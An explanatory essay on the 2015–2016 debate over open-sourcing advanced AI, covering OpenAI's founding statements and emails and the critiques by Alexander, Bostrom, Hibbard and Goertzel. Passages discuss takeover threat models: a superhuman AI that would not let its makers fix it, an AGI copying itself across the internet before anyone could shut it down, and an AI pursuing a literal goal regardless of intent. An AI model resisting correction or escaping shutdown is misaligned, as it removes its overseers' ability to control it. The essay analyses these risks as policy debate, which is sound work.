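# The nuclear weapons objection to open-sourcing advanced AI, 2015–2016

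## What OpenAI proposed in December 2015

OpenAI, the artificial intelligence (AI) company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders thought that machines might one day match or surpass human intelligence, and that the safest way to get there was to spread the technology widely, so that no single company or person could use it to dominate everyone else. Critics objected within days. They argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would be more like a nuclear weapon than ordinary software, and that giving every household a nuclear weapon would make nobody safer. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Much of the disagreement is about whether people who defend themselves with AI can keep up with people who attack with it.

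OpenAI (2015) published *Introducing OpenAI* on Friday, December 11. Its named authors were Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who had left Google to direct the new laboratory's research. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups. They and other donors, including the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing arm, committed $1 billion but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The founders had put the figure at $100 million in an earlier draft, but Musk asked for a much bigger one because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

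That exchange comes from the founders' private emails, which became public years later, largely through the court case between Musk and Altman. The emails also help in judging how much to read into the announcement, which was partly a recruiting notice. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that the launch coincided with the field's biggest technical conference, held that week in Montreal. The announcement has only one sentence on why AI should be widely spread.

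In that sentence they wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and widely shared, but copies of the text differ on how widely. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. That copy has the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review quoted the same words a day later. The copy on OpenAI's site lacks "safely", as does the quotation in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), also from launch day. It is unclear when and why the wording changed. The difference matters a little because "safely" is the only sign in the public text that the founders saw a safety limit on sharing.

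### What "open" covered

OpenAI promised in writing to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported a broader promise, that the group would make any advances public. In a launch-day interview that he and Musk gave to the journalist Steven Levy for Backchannel, an online technology magazine, Altman similarly said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

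Each item on the list gives outsiders something different. A paper explains an idea, and a competent team can rebuild the system from it. Code saves that team months of work. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so sharing one removes a legal obstacle but teaches nothing new. A laboratory can also share its data, the examples from which a system learns, but the founders did not promise this in the announcement.

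In a passage of the interview that Alexander reproduces, Altman also said that anyone who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. A company could therefore use that work to build a closed product. In 2016 OpenAI told the US tax authorities that it would release its software under open source licenses and keep ownership of its intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It could do both because an open source license is a permission that the owner grants.

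The list did not include trained models. Most AI progress in those years came from neural networks. A neural network consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the program performs well. Later arguments about open AI have mostly concerned open-weight models, which are trained models that anyone can download, run and retrain. In 2015, whether to release weights was a side issue. The founders themselves described existing systems as "impressive but narrow". One system recognized objects in photographs and another transcribed speech, and neither would have been much use to someone planning mass murder. A team that had the paper, the code and suitable data could also often train its own version without the original weights.

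Sutskever wrote to Musk in February 2016 that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing. He thought such ideas came from top people, and that large computing clusters helped but mattered less. Google had just released TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems, and Facebook had released the hardware design of an AI server called Big Sur. So when people argued in 2015 and 2016 about open-sourcing AI, they mainly had in mind the research papers and source code that others would need to rebuild a system. Critics feared that publishing these would show others how to build one.

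### The exception for dangerous technology

The founders never planned to publish everything. In June 2015, before the project had a name, Altman proposed to Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In October, in *YC Research*, Altman (2015) announced the nonprofit that was then meant to house the AI group. He wrote that its researchers would decide when to release their work, and that there would be a process for dealing with technology that could be dangerous.

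He set out that process in an email to Musk on November 20, 2015. The organization's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. Musk replied within two hours that he wanted more independence from Y Combinator and a different pay structure. He did not ask to change the release rule.

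Two days later Brockman sent Musk a link to a draft announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, in which the group promised to share its work freely "at the researchers' discretion and with an exception for safety". The published text omitted the explicit exception. The certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, included a looser qualification, that the corporation would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

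Brockman said much the same in March 2016, when a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. He drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He also wrote that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research, which is a different commitment from giving away the research itself.

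This weakens but doesn't refute any criticism that assumes the founders meant to publish every result regardless of danger. Readers in December 2015 had the public statements but didn't know about the emails. Board consent also helps only if the directors recognize a danger before release, since nobody can recall a paper once other laboratories have read it. The arrangement is also somewhat awkward, because a group that wanted to prevent a few people from controlling AI planned to let five people decide what everybody else could have.

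### The case for many AIs

The founders made their safety argument in the Levy interview. Musk said that some people favored a small number of AIs and others favored many, and that "probably many is good". He wanted each AI tied to the will of an individual person. When Levy asked what that meant, Musk compared it to a phone. In a passage that the blog post *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reprints, he said that email, social media and apps already make their users in effect superhuman, and that people think of these things as extensions of themselves. The alternative he had in mind was one large central intelligence, separate from everybody.

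Altman wanted freely available AI rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether OpenAI's own work could surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected that it would, but that everyone would be able to use it, rather than perhaps only Google.

Levy then asked whether OpenAI wouldn't be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used what it released. Musk called the question excellent and said the founders had debated it quite a bit. In an answer that The Kurzweil Library quotes in full, Altman said that most humans are good and together they contain the few who are not. In the same way, he expected, "many, many AIs will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought this much likelier than a future with a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If that one AI went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it, he said,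 nothing could counteract it. Musk said the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because if everyone had AI powers, no person or small group could have an AI superpower.

In this many-AIs reply, Altman claimed that Dr. Evil would be less dangerous among millions of other AI owners than in sole possession of the strongest AI on earth. He did not claim that Dr. Evil would be harmless with an open-source AI. Brockman added a condition in his draft for *Wired*: many agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities".

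In their emails, Altman and Musk worried specifically about Google, which owned DeepMind, then among the strongest AI laboratories in the world. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its philosophy of one mind to rule the world. Musk was describing a rival, and DeepMind's staff would probably have disputed that description.

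Musk put the fear more generally in September 2016, when he told Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, that it would be very dangerous for one company or a small set of individuals to control advanced AI. Even if the owners meant well, he said, a dictator might steal it, or a country might send its intelligence agency to take it. On this view, secrecy offers little protection because a closely held AI is the thing most worth stealing. Musk said distributing AI widely was the best alternative he could come up with, but that somebody else might find a better one.

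### Offense, defense and the speed of AI

Whether good people's AIs can contain Dr. Evil's depends partly on the kind of harm he has in mind. The *offense–defense balance* is how hard it is to cause a harm compared with how hard it is to prevent or contain it. Breaking a shop window takes a brick and a second, while protecting a street of them takes shutters on every shop or a guard who stays awake all night. Giving every honest passer-by a brick wouldn't help, because a brick can't stop another brick. Breaking windows is therefore *offense-dominant*, meaning that it costs much less, or takes much less time, to do than to prevent, even when both sides have the same tools. In the debate over open AI, the tool that both sides have is AI. Streets still have shop windows because few people want to break them and a new pane is cheap. In his answer to Levy, Altman assumed that the worst uses of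 AI would be at least as manageable.

Altman had come close to stating the problem ten months earlier. In February 2015, in *The Software Revolution*, he named AI and synthetic biology as technologies that could give small groups, or even individuals, a tremendous capability to cause harm. He thought that neither secrecy laws nor attempts to halt progress would work. He recommended sensible legal safeguards and hard work to ensure that the good side gained a bigger edge from technology than bad actors did. He wrote that if people can synthesize new diseases, maybe they can synthesize vaccines, and if they can make a bad AI, maybe they can make a good AI that stops it.

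In the same post, Altman compared AI with the atomic bomb, which he thought had taught people the wrong lesson. He argued that a bomb is hard to make because enriching uranium takes so much energy that it effectively requires the resources of a nation, while an AI that could end human life might require only a few hundred people in an office building with laptops. So one of OpenAI's founders had considered the nuclear comparison before the critics made it, and had concluded that AI would be harder to contain than the bomb.

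A *hard takeoff* is a jump from weak to far-superhuman AI so fast that nobody has time to react. In Alexander's example, a machine is as smart as a cow on January 1, and by February 1 it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. Altman's idea that many AIs would restrain a few requires a period when many people have AIs of similar strength, and a hard takeoff might leave no such period.

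The *control problem* is the problem of building an AI that does what its designers intend. Programmers face a small version of it when a computer does what they told it to do instead of what they meant. In the announcement, the founders had warned of the damage AI could do if "built or used incorrectly". The many-AIs reply addresses incorrect use but offers little against incorrect building, because an owner who cannot direct his AI cannot use it against Dr. Evil's. In his 2016 conversation with Altman, Musk suggested a solution that relied on a brain link that did not exist. If the link were fast enough to let people merge with AI, and anyone who wanted it could have it, the control problem would be solved too, because "we are the AI, collectively".

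## The objection as its authors wrote it

Scott Alexander posted *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on December 17, 2015, six days after OpenAI's announcement. The Future of Life Institute also has a copy online, and it is blunter than the one on the blog. In the institute's copy, Alexander says he thinks AI will pass from below human to above human intelligence "very quickly, very dangerously". In the blog copy, he only asks what would follow if progress were not slow and control not easy. The institute's copy is probably the earlier text, because the first reader to comment on the blog repeated a sentence about H. G. Wells that now appears only in that copy. Alexander seems to have softened the essay after posting it. Quotations from him are from the blog copy unless the institute's is named.

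### The Model T bomb

The essay opens with an invented history that starts from Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which described atomic bombs that a man could carry in a handbag. Alexander asks the reader to suppose that a group of rich and learned people took this seriously around 1920, and feared that the first country with such a bomb, say America, would rule the world. They pay for a Manhattan Project of their own. They learn that a bomb needs uranium, which alarms them further, because uranium is rare enough for one country to corner the supply. They then find a design that needs no uranium, and anyone who understands it can build one from the parts of a Model T engine. But a builder who gets it slightly wrong sets it off on the workbench and destroys half the planet. The group mails instructions to every household in the world so that no country can monopolize the bomb, and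 within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

The group stands for OpenAI's founders, and the country they fear stands for a company such as Google. In the story, the bombs go off and end the world without anyone attacking, because the bomb is hard to build correctly and a great many people try. This cause matters most for the later debate.

If N households each try once to build a bomb, and each has an independent chance p of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the risk is about 1 in 100,000 with ten builders and 63 percent with a million. A household that builds its bomb safely doesn't protect its neighbors from one that makes a mistake. Altman's hope that the good majority would restrain the few doesn't apply here, because the few cause disaster by accident and nobody could step in after the first one.

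By itself, the story proves nothing about AI, because Alexander invented a bomb for which openness would be fatal. He still has to show that a badly built AI would cause an accident on that scale, which he tries to do in the middle of the essay.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander quotes the exchange in which Levy asked about Dr. Evil, then rejects the question. If Dr. Evil were using a superintelligent AI, he jokes, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". His main point is that it is very unlikely that anyone will be able to direct the first superintelligence, so he would gladly settle for a villain who could.

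Alexander replaces Dr. Evil with two other characters, following Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't think about the danger and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests makes Dr. Amoral's job easier, so he wins any race in which they start even. Alexander writes that people worried about AI had always hoped Dr. Good would have a head start, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good.

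Publication removes that head start. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out the principles of AI and posts its findings online, but waits to build the full system until it has done the safety work. Meanwhile, Dr. Amoral downloads the findings and runs them on his supercomputer. Alexander concludes that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

The later post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which refers readers to Alexander's essay, turned this into a criticism of OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind. It argued that DeepMind had at least put some resources into safety research, and that OpenAI's published results would make it easier for others to become close competitors without doing the same.

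### The two conditions

Alexander acknowledges that his objection depends on a hard takeoff and an unsolved control problem. If AI improves slowly, he expects many AIs of roughly equal strength, which people can adjust until they cooperate well. The important question is then who controls them, and he grants that "OpenAI's model makes the most sense" in this case.

He gives several reasons to expect a hard takeoff, most of them from biology. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to early humans with spears, but humans got from spears to nuclear weapons in only tens of thousands of years. He imagines a scale of animal intelligence based on how much evolutionary work each step took, with a nematode worm at 1, a cow at 90, a chimpanzee at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and a modern human at 100. On this scale, nearly everything that matters to us happens between 99.9 and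 100. He also thinks human intelligence is limited by rather silly things, such as the width of the birth canal, that don't limit computers. Once researchers have a machine as smart as a cow, perhaps they need only simulate more neurons to get a human mind, and ten times as many again to get something far beyond it.

These are analogies, and Alexander made up the scale. It suggests that a small change in design can make a large difference in ability, but it is little evidence of how long engineers would take to make the change. A commenter called Gbdub pointed out that blue whales have enormous brains and no space program, so brain size can't be all that matters. He also noted that Alexander had argued elsewhere in the comments that the step from rat to human is a difference in kind, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that adding neurons leads to superintelligence.

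Alexander uses Google Maps to illustrate the problem of control. It has a simple job, excellent engineers and tens of millions of daily users who effectively test it, yet it still occasionally directs people off a cliff or across an ocean to reach a nearby store. Google fixes such errors quietly, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them fix it. Testing the cow-level machine also wouldn't settle how the superhuman one will behave, since the superhuman one has many more ways to cause trouble. The careful builder therefore needs a long time at the cow level, and she loses that time if anyone can download her work.

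In the comments, a reader named Daniel raised a good challenge to this part of the argument. He said that researchers can test whether faults get worse as programs get smarter. If a rat-level AI proved dangerous in unexpected ways, OpenAI's published results would alarm everyone and justify regulating the whole field, including private laboratories. Alexander replied that some faults appear only at human level. Evolution gave animals a desire for sex because it led to offspring, and this worked for worms, rats and monkeys. It failed only with humans, who were clever enough to invent contraception, so studying rats would not have revealed the problem.

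Another reader, Dirdle, added that each fault OpenAI found and fixed in a simple system would look like a success and make people less worried about the next one, while somebody might still be running an old copy without the fix. This objection applies to open software in particular, because a company that keeps its program on its own machines can correct every copy at once, but a publisher of open code can't make people install the fix.

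Others doubted that a superintelligence would misread its instructions. Michael Watts described colleagues who wanted an email subject line that people would be sure to open. He suggested telling customers that someone might have stolen their credit card details. Everybody laughed, because the suggestion met the stated goal perfectly and was obviously out of the question. He asked why a superintelligence would understand this less well than an office full of people. A commenter called Butler replied that it might understand and not care, since it would pursue the goal it had been given. Another commenter, Vox Imperatoris, argued that programmers have to set the goal while the system is still too simple to know what they mean, and that the smarter system that grows out of it keeps that goal. TheAncientGeek disagreed and thought this described one possible design, and a poor one, since a builder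 could tell the machine to work out what the goal means as it learns more. The commenters did not settle the question. Alexander's argument depends on the answer, because Dr. Amoral's haste is much less dangerous if a clever machine tends to get its instructions right.

### What a monopoly would cost

Openness might still be worth the risk if the alternative were bad enough, but Alexander finds none of the things OpenAI's founders might fear comparable with the end of humanity. If one company dominates the market for a useful program, competitors may overtake it, as Apple and Google overtook Microsoft, which people once expected to take over the internet. Inequality may not be a great problem either, because software costs almost nothing to copy, and rich people having better versions of things is not a catastrophe. If a company grows too powerful, the government can break it up or regulate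 it. Even a Google that secretly became stronger than the US government would not trouble him much, because he doubts that its co-founder Larry Page would rule worse than many actual rulers.

Alexander returns to Dr. Evil once in this passage. To beat the government, an owner would need an AI that outgrew the US military before anyone could respond and stayed obedient while doing so. In that case, Alexander writes, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", and giving him the research would be a mistake. This misuse argument takes up a sentence or two, and it too depends on speed.

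He then turns to the real history of nuclear weapons, which for a few years only the United States had. Apart from bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he says, it mostly failed to press its advantage, and it let the Russians steal the designs. Now several countries have the bomb and "things are pretty okay". If Americans had been so afraid of their own government's brief lead that they gave plans for "extremely unstable super-nukes" to every library, he argues, everyone would probably be dead.

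Alexander is arguing that a temporary monopoly did less harm than giving away dangerous plans would have done. One can accept that and still find "pretty okay" too cheerful. In the comments, a reader called Hackworth replied that the world had escaped all-out nuclear war more than once by luck. How far the record supports either of them is a question for historians of nuclear weapons. But Alexander is again comparing a monopoly with an *unstable* weapon, so he is still talking about accidents.

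In his next line, Alexander recalls that Musk called AIs "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and writes that Musk is right, "so AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should". The institute's copy omits "potentially" from Musk's remark, which turns a warning about what AI might become into a flat statement about AI. Using Musk's words against his own project makes a neat ending, and it is probably the part of the essay that a hurried reader remembers. But people keep real bomb designs secret mainly because someone might build a bomb and use it, not because an amateur might blow himself up, so a reader who saw only this line would naturally suppose that Alexander was worried about Dr. Evil.

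He ended by hoping that Musk, Altman and Thiel knew something he didn't, since they had plainly read the same books he had. Conversations with people in the field had given him the impression that competition was so intense that a careful team could hardly keep up, and OpenAI looked to him like an act of desperation. He also hoped its leaders had a process for deciding which results to hold back. Altman had privately proposed one to Musk four weeks earlier.

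### Good people with bombs

On December 26 an investor in AI startups made the nuclear comparison differently on his blog. He asked whether it would be wise to make it easy for everyone to build a nuclear bomb, on the theory that the world is safe if a few bad people have bombs but more good people do. His question substitutes bombs for AIs in the many-AIs reply. In his version, the bombs work as designed and the danger is how somebody might use one.

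The question has force because one nuclear weapon can't stop another, though he doesn't say so. A good person who owns one can threaten revenge, which may discourage an attacker who fears it, but can't save a city from an attacker who doesn't. For the comparison to work for AI, one has to show that a good person's AI is similarly useless for defense.

He argued that the good AIs would fail because of head starts. An AI that began improving itself a few hours before the others could pull so far ahead that none would ever catch it, and could then delay or damage its rivals. He then argued that OpenAI does no good whether or not AI accelerates in this way. If it doesn't, smart people will soon catch up with any leader, so there is no monopoly to fear. If it does, spreading the technology widely raises the chance that somebody "careless, or worse, nefarious" gets there first.

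The dilemma overlooks that a company could keep a lasting advantage through money, data or patents, without an intelligence explosion. Altman and Musk had worried about Google's lead well before anyone built a self-improving machine. The investor also thought OpenAI would probably back the wrong technical approach, since AI had many approaches and researchers had laughed at the currently successful one for two decades. If he was right, OpenAI's publications would be fairly harmless. He also trusted the people who already led the field, partly because he thought intelligence and wisdom tend to go together, but he offered no evidence that they do.

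His phrase "careless, or worse, nefarious" presents two dangers as if they differed only in degree. They rest on different assumptions, and a reply to one may not answer the other.

### The two arguments written out

Alexander's argument is about accidents. It can be put like this:

1. An AI far more intelligent than people will be disastrous unless its builders have solved the control problem.
2. The safety work takes a long time, so a careless builder who starts level with a careful one will finish first.
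3. Takeoff is hard, so nobody will be able to correct the first such AI or catch up with it.
4. Publishing AI research lets careless builders start level with careful ones.
5. Therefore publishing AI research makes disaster more likely.

The question about good people with bombs leads to an argument about misuse:

1. A powerful AI will do what its owner wants.
2. A few people will want to cause mass harm, and a powerful AI would enable them to do it.
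3. Everyone else, with AI of similar strength, will be unable to prevent or contain the harm.
4. Publishing AI research gives such people an AI that they would otherwise lack.
5. Therefore publishing AI research makes mass harm more likely.

The accident argument doesn't assume that anyone intends harm, but it fails if takeoff is slow enough for people to notice a fault and repair it, or if control turns out to be easy. The misuse argument doesn't require a hard takeoff, but it depends on its third premise, that some harms are offense-dominant. Neither Alexander nor the investor gave a reason for that premise that would hold in a slow takeoff. Altman's claim that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor directly contradicts it. The same claim does little against the accident argument, because even a million well-behaved AIs would not help if they arrived a month too late.

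The first premises are also in tension, since the owner can't direct his AI in the accident argument but can in the misuse argument. They don't quite contradict each other, because someone who wants mass harm may need little control over an AI, just as an arsonist needs little control over a fire. He may manage with an AI that would be useless to an owner with more exact wishes. Still, evidence that AI is getting easier to steer would weaken the case for expecting an accident and strengthen the case for expecting misuse, so a person who treats the two as one argument can't tell which way such evidence should move him.

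Readers noticed that offense mattered, even when they did not develop the point. A commenter called DiscoveredJoys wrote under Alexander's essay that if the law let drivers mount machine guns on their cars and use them, far fewer cars would be on the road after a few weeks. Most of those drivers are presumably decent people, but their guns, like the bricks, would not protect anyone.

### The founders' private answer

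The essay reached OpenAI's leaders quickly. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a January 2, 2016, message to Musk from a sender whose name is redacted. The sender said that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world, linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious points, and asked for Musk's counterarguments.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman the same morning, and Sutskever answered 48 minutes later. He accurately summarized the essay as saying that, if takeoff is hard and safety makes AI more difficult to build, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with overwhelming computing power to build a dangerous one. He did not dispute any of this, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant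 that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, for recruitment purposes. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

When the founders encountered the accident argument in private, they accepted that it would apply later and planned to change course before then. Sutskever didn't mention the argument that many AIs would stop the bad ones. His reason for openness in the meantime was hiring, which was very different from the public case Altman and Musk had made to Levy three weeks earlier.

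The plan was Sutskever's answer to a worry about hard takeoff, in which the last stretch of AI development goes very fast. But a laboratory that plans to become less open as it nears advanced AI has to know that it is near, and in a hard takeoff it might not know until too late. The plan works much better in a slow takeoff, though Alexander had less of an objection to that case to begin with.

OpenAI (2024) published part of the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, as evidence that Musk understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, and its main text cuts the quotation off with an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment. Musk's "Yup" also needs a little care, since it answers a message that makes several points.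 In April 2016, when a New York Times reporter asked for his views, Musk wrote to his aide that the wise course was to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He may have seen no conflict between this and his earlier reply, because people can share power over a technology without publishing how to build it.

An OpenAI researcher said something similar in public within a few months. In an interview that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna quoted in March 2016, the interviewer asked him what would happen if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. He said that they would have to talk about it, that OpenAI was not obligated to share everything, and that "in that sense the name of the company is a misnomer".

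### The published replies

Krakovna quoted the interview because she was arguing with people who wanted more openness than OpenAI did. In an article with a petition attached, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues had called for AI development "as open and transparent as possible", so that the whole human race would build AI for itself instead of a small group imposing it. They compared AI with computer security, where there are many technical vulnerabilities to find. On March 15, in *Getting the word out about the petition*, Hibbard (2016) asked an online discussion group to publicize the petition. Krakovna replied that she favored transparency about what AI is used for and how it works, but that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous. In one sentence, she mentioned both buggy code that could do harm in the hands of laypeople and code without safeguards against bad actors.

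Hibbard posted a response the next day. That August, Krakovna (2016) surveyed the debate in *Clopen AI*, listing the OpenAI announcement, Alexander's essay, "a response to the latter" and Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). Her text does not name the response, but it is very probably an article dated March 16, the same day as Hibbard's reply to her, that answers Alexander's essay by title.

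In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) argued directly against a hard takeoff. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The winner of the race to build it would already be using its machines fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden leap. Intelligence also depends on knowledge, he argued, and a machine has to gather knowledge by interacting with the world, which takes time. He also noted that across mammal brains that differ ten-thousandfold in volume, the typical number of steps linking one part of the network to another stays at about 2.6, and each neuron needs more connections as the brain grows. If AI works like a brain, adding neurons may therefore get steadily harder. This is a fair answer to Alexander's extra zero, although it too is an analogy with animals, and nobody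 had shown that AI must follow it.

Hibbard concluded that a machine that uses so many resources and interacts so much with the world would be hard to hide. Governments could use AIs that are good at detecting other AIs to find and shut down Dr. Evil's or Dr. Amoral's secret project, provided that public opinion was overwhelmingly against secret projects. He later made the same case in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, where he wrote that having the algorithms is "not such a big advantage" to bad actors, whose systems would still need data about the world.

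Hibbard's proposal is more specific than anything Altman told Levy. Altman expected the good AIs to stop the bad ones but did not say how, while Hibbard proposed catching a bad actor's project before it was finished. This fits the case that both Alexander and Sutskever described, since Alexander's Dr. Amoral has a supercomputer and Sutskever's unscrupulous builder has overwhelming hardware. But the police need time to act, so the proposal works only if Hibbard is right that takeoff will be slow. A search for giant computers would also miss a bad actor who could do harm with a small system, or with a trained model that someone else had paid to build.

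Hibbard also rejected the many-AIs picture. He expected a few very large AIs, because intelligence earns money and money buys more intelligence, so latecomers would fall further behind. He wanted transparency so that people could keep watch over those few. He most feared that companies would use AI to persuade people so subtly in ordinary conversation that the companies would end up controlling society. Alexander had said that a government could pass complicated regulations against exploitation. Hibbard answered that industries capture their regulators most easily when the subject is complicated. He pointed to Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because of trade secrets. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good is really good, which Alexander's story establishes only by her name.

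The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a co-founder of the open-source project OpenCog, gave a different kind of answer in *Transparent AGI* (March 20, 2016). He conceded that leaving any particular AGI with a chosen group of well-meaning people might well be safer than spreading knowledge of it. That would depend, he wrote, on how well-meaning they really were, how many clever and malicious people were around, how much computing power the system needed, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over being kept out.

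He objected that critics treat the AI as fixed and ask only who should have it, whereas the choice between open and closed development affects what gets built. He thought an open project was much more likely to produce a robust and beneficial system, because it draws in many kinds of people and has no particular commercial aim to bias them. One should therefore compare the chances of things going wrong in the hands of malicious people, well-meaning people, and people with narrow commercial or military goals. Openness probably increases the danger from malicious people, but if it also makes the system better, it may reduce the danger from the other groups by more.

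The comparison is sensible, but the result depends on a claim that Goertzel supported mostly with hope and the example of Linux, the open-source operating system. Linux is evidence that volunteers can write excellent technical software, but not that they would take more care than a closed team over a program that could do irreversible damage on its first run. Goertzel also granted that if powerful AI came down to a fairly simple trick, there was a reasonable argument for keeping it secret, assuming one trusted the people who held it. But he expected powerful AI to be much more complicated, assembled over years from many parts, and thought it would leak from any large company as employees changed jobs. He denied that his opponents had a knockout argument against openness, though he didn't claim to have one for it.

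In her August post, Krakovna still thought it extremely unsafe to release everything needed to run an AGI, especially before anyone had debugged and tested it and safeguarded it against bad actors. Anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it might copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down. But complete secrecy also seemed really bad to her, so she proposed deciding separately what to do about papers, data and the different parts of the code.

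## What the many-AIs reply assumed about defense

The founders said little more than their critics about whether good people's AIs could stop a bad person's. Their most careful statement was Brockman's March 2016 draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The fact-checker had asked whether OpenAI thought that giving as many people as possible the most sophisticated AI possible was humanity's best chance of stopping a too-smart AI in private hands. Brockman found the idea appealing because many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but he wrote that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

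For this to work, at least three things have to be true:

1. The bad actor's AI is no stronger than the AIs of the people who oppose him.
2. Those people notice what he is doing, and act, before the harm is done.
3. Stopping the attack costs no more than carrying it out.

Brockman mentioned only equal capability, which isn't enough for defense, since having a brick doesn't protect anyone from another brick. The cost condition is a little too strict, because many defenders can sometimes share an expense that an attacker bears alone. Brockman also wrote about "any one" bad actor, but a large population may contain several at once.

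### Whether openness makes AIs equal

Nick Bostrom circulated *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a technical report in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017. He quoted Musk's case for giving everyone AI and agreed with part of it. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more people can run AI close to the best available. This makes one developer less likely to monopolize the benefits.

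Computing power is also unequally distributed, but Bostrom considered this inequality fairly safe. Computing power is spread over many countries, anyone with money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. He thought a small group was more likely to stumble on a crucial algorithm than to acquire most of the world's computers. Openness would therefore tend to give influence over AI to governments, elites and ordinary people in proportion to the wealth and power they already have.

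He also described a case in which openness has the opposite effect. Suppose computers are already fast enough for superintelligence and only some ideas are missing. In his simple model, AI requires k key ideas. In a given period, a lone researcher finds each one with probability p, and a larger group does so with a higher probability q. The group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If p is 10 percent, for example, ten researchers working together have a 65 percent chance of finding each idea. When AI requires five ideas and everyone works in secret, the group is about 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. When other people have published four of the five, it is only 6.5 times as likely. If the last idea sets off a hard takeoff, openness will have made it more likely that a very small group ends up far ahead of everyone else, which the founders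 wanted to prevent.

Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic, but it shows that publishing research openly makes AIs equal only until someone adds something important in private.

### Bostrom's cheap organism

Bostrom also supplied the premise the misuse argument lacked. He asked readers to suppose that, as biotechnology matures, it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that can wreak havoc on the natural environment, while protecting against it remains prohibitively expensive. In a world with many independent decision-makers, he expected that somebody would eventually release it or let it out, whether by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt, or out of a wish to end the world. He thought the chance of avoiding this shrank as more independent actors had the technology.

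He added that if biotechnology turned out not to favor the attacker, perhaps cyberwarfare, advanced drones, or molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) would. Or it might be something nobody had thought of yet, which superintelligent AIs would develop.

Bostrom made the offense–defense balance a much more explicit part of the case against openness than Alexander did. Alexander's objection needed a hard takeoff and an unsolved control problem, but the organism requires neither. Even if its owner understands it perfectly and everybody else has had equally good AI for years, they still lose because protection takes too many resources.

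Bostrom said only that offense "could turn out" to have the advantage at some level of technology, and that a world unable to coordinate would then be in trouble. He did not claim that such an organism was possible. His argument is still hard to dismiss, because even if the organism, the drones and the nanotechnology are each unlikely, at least one of them might work.

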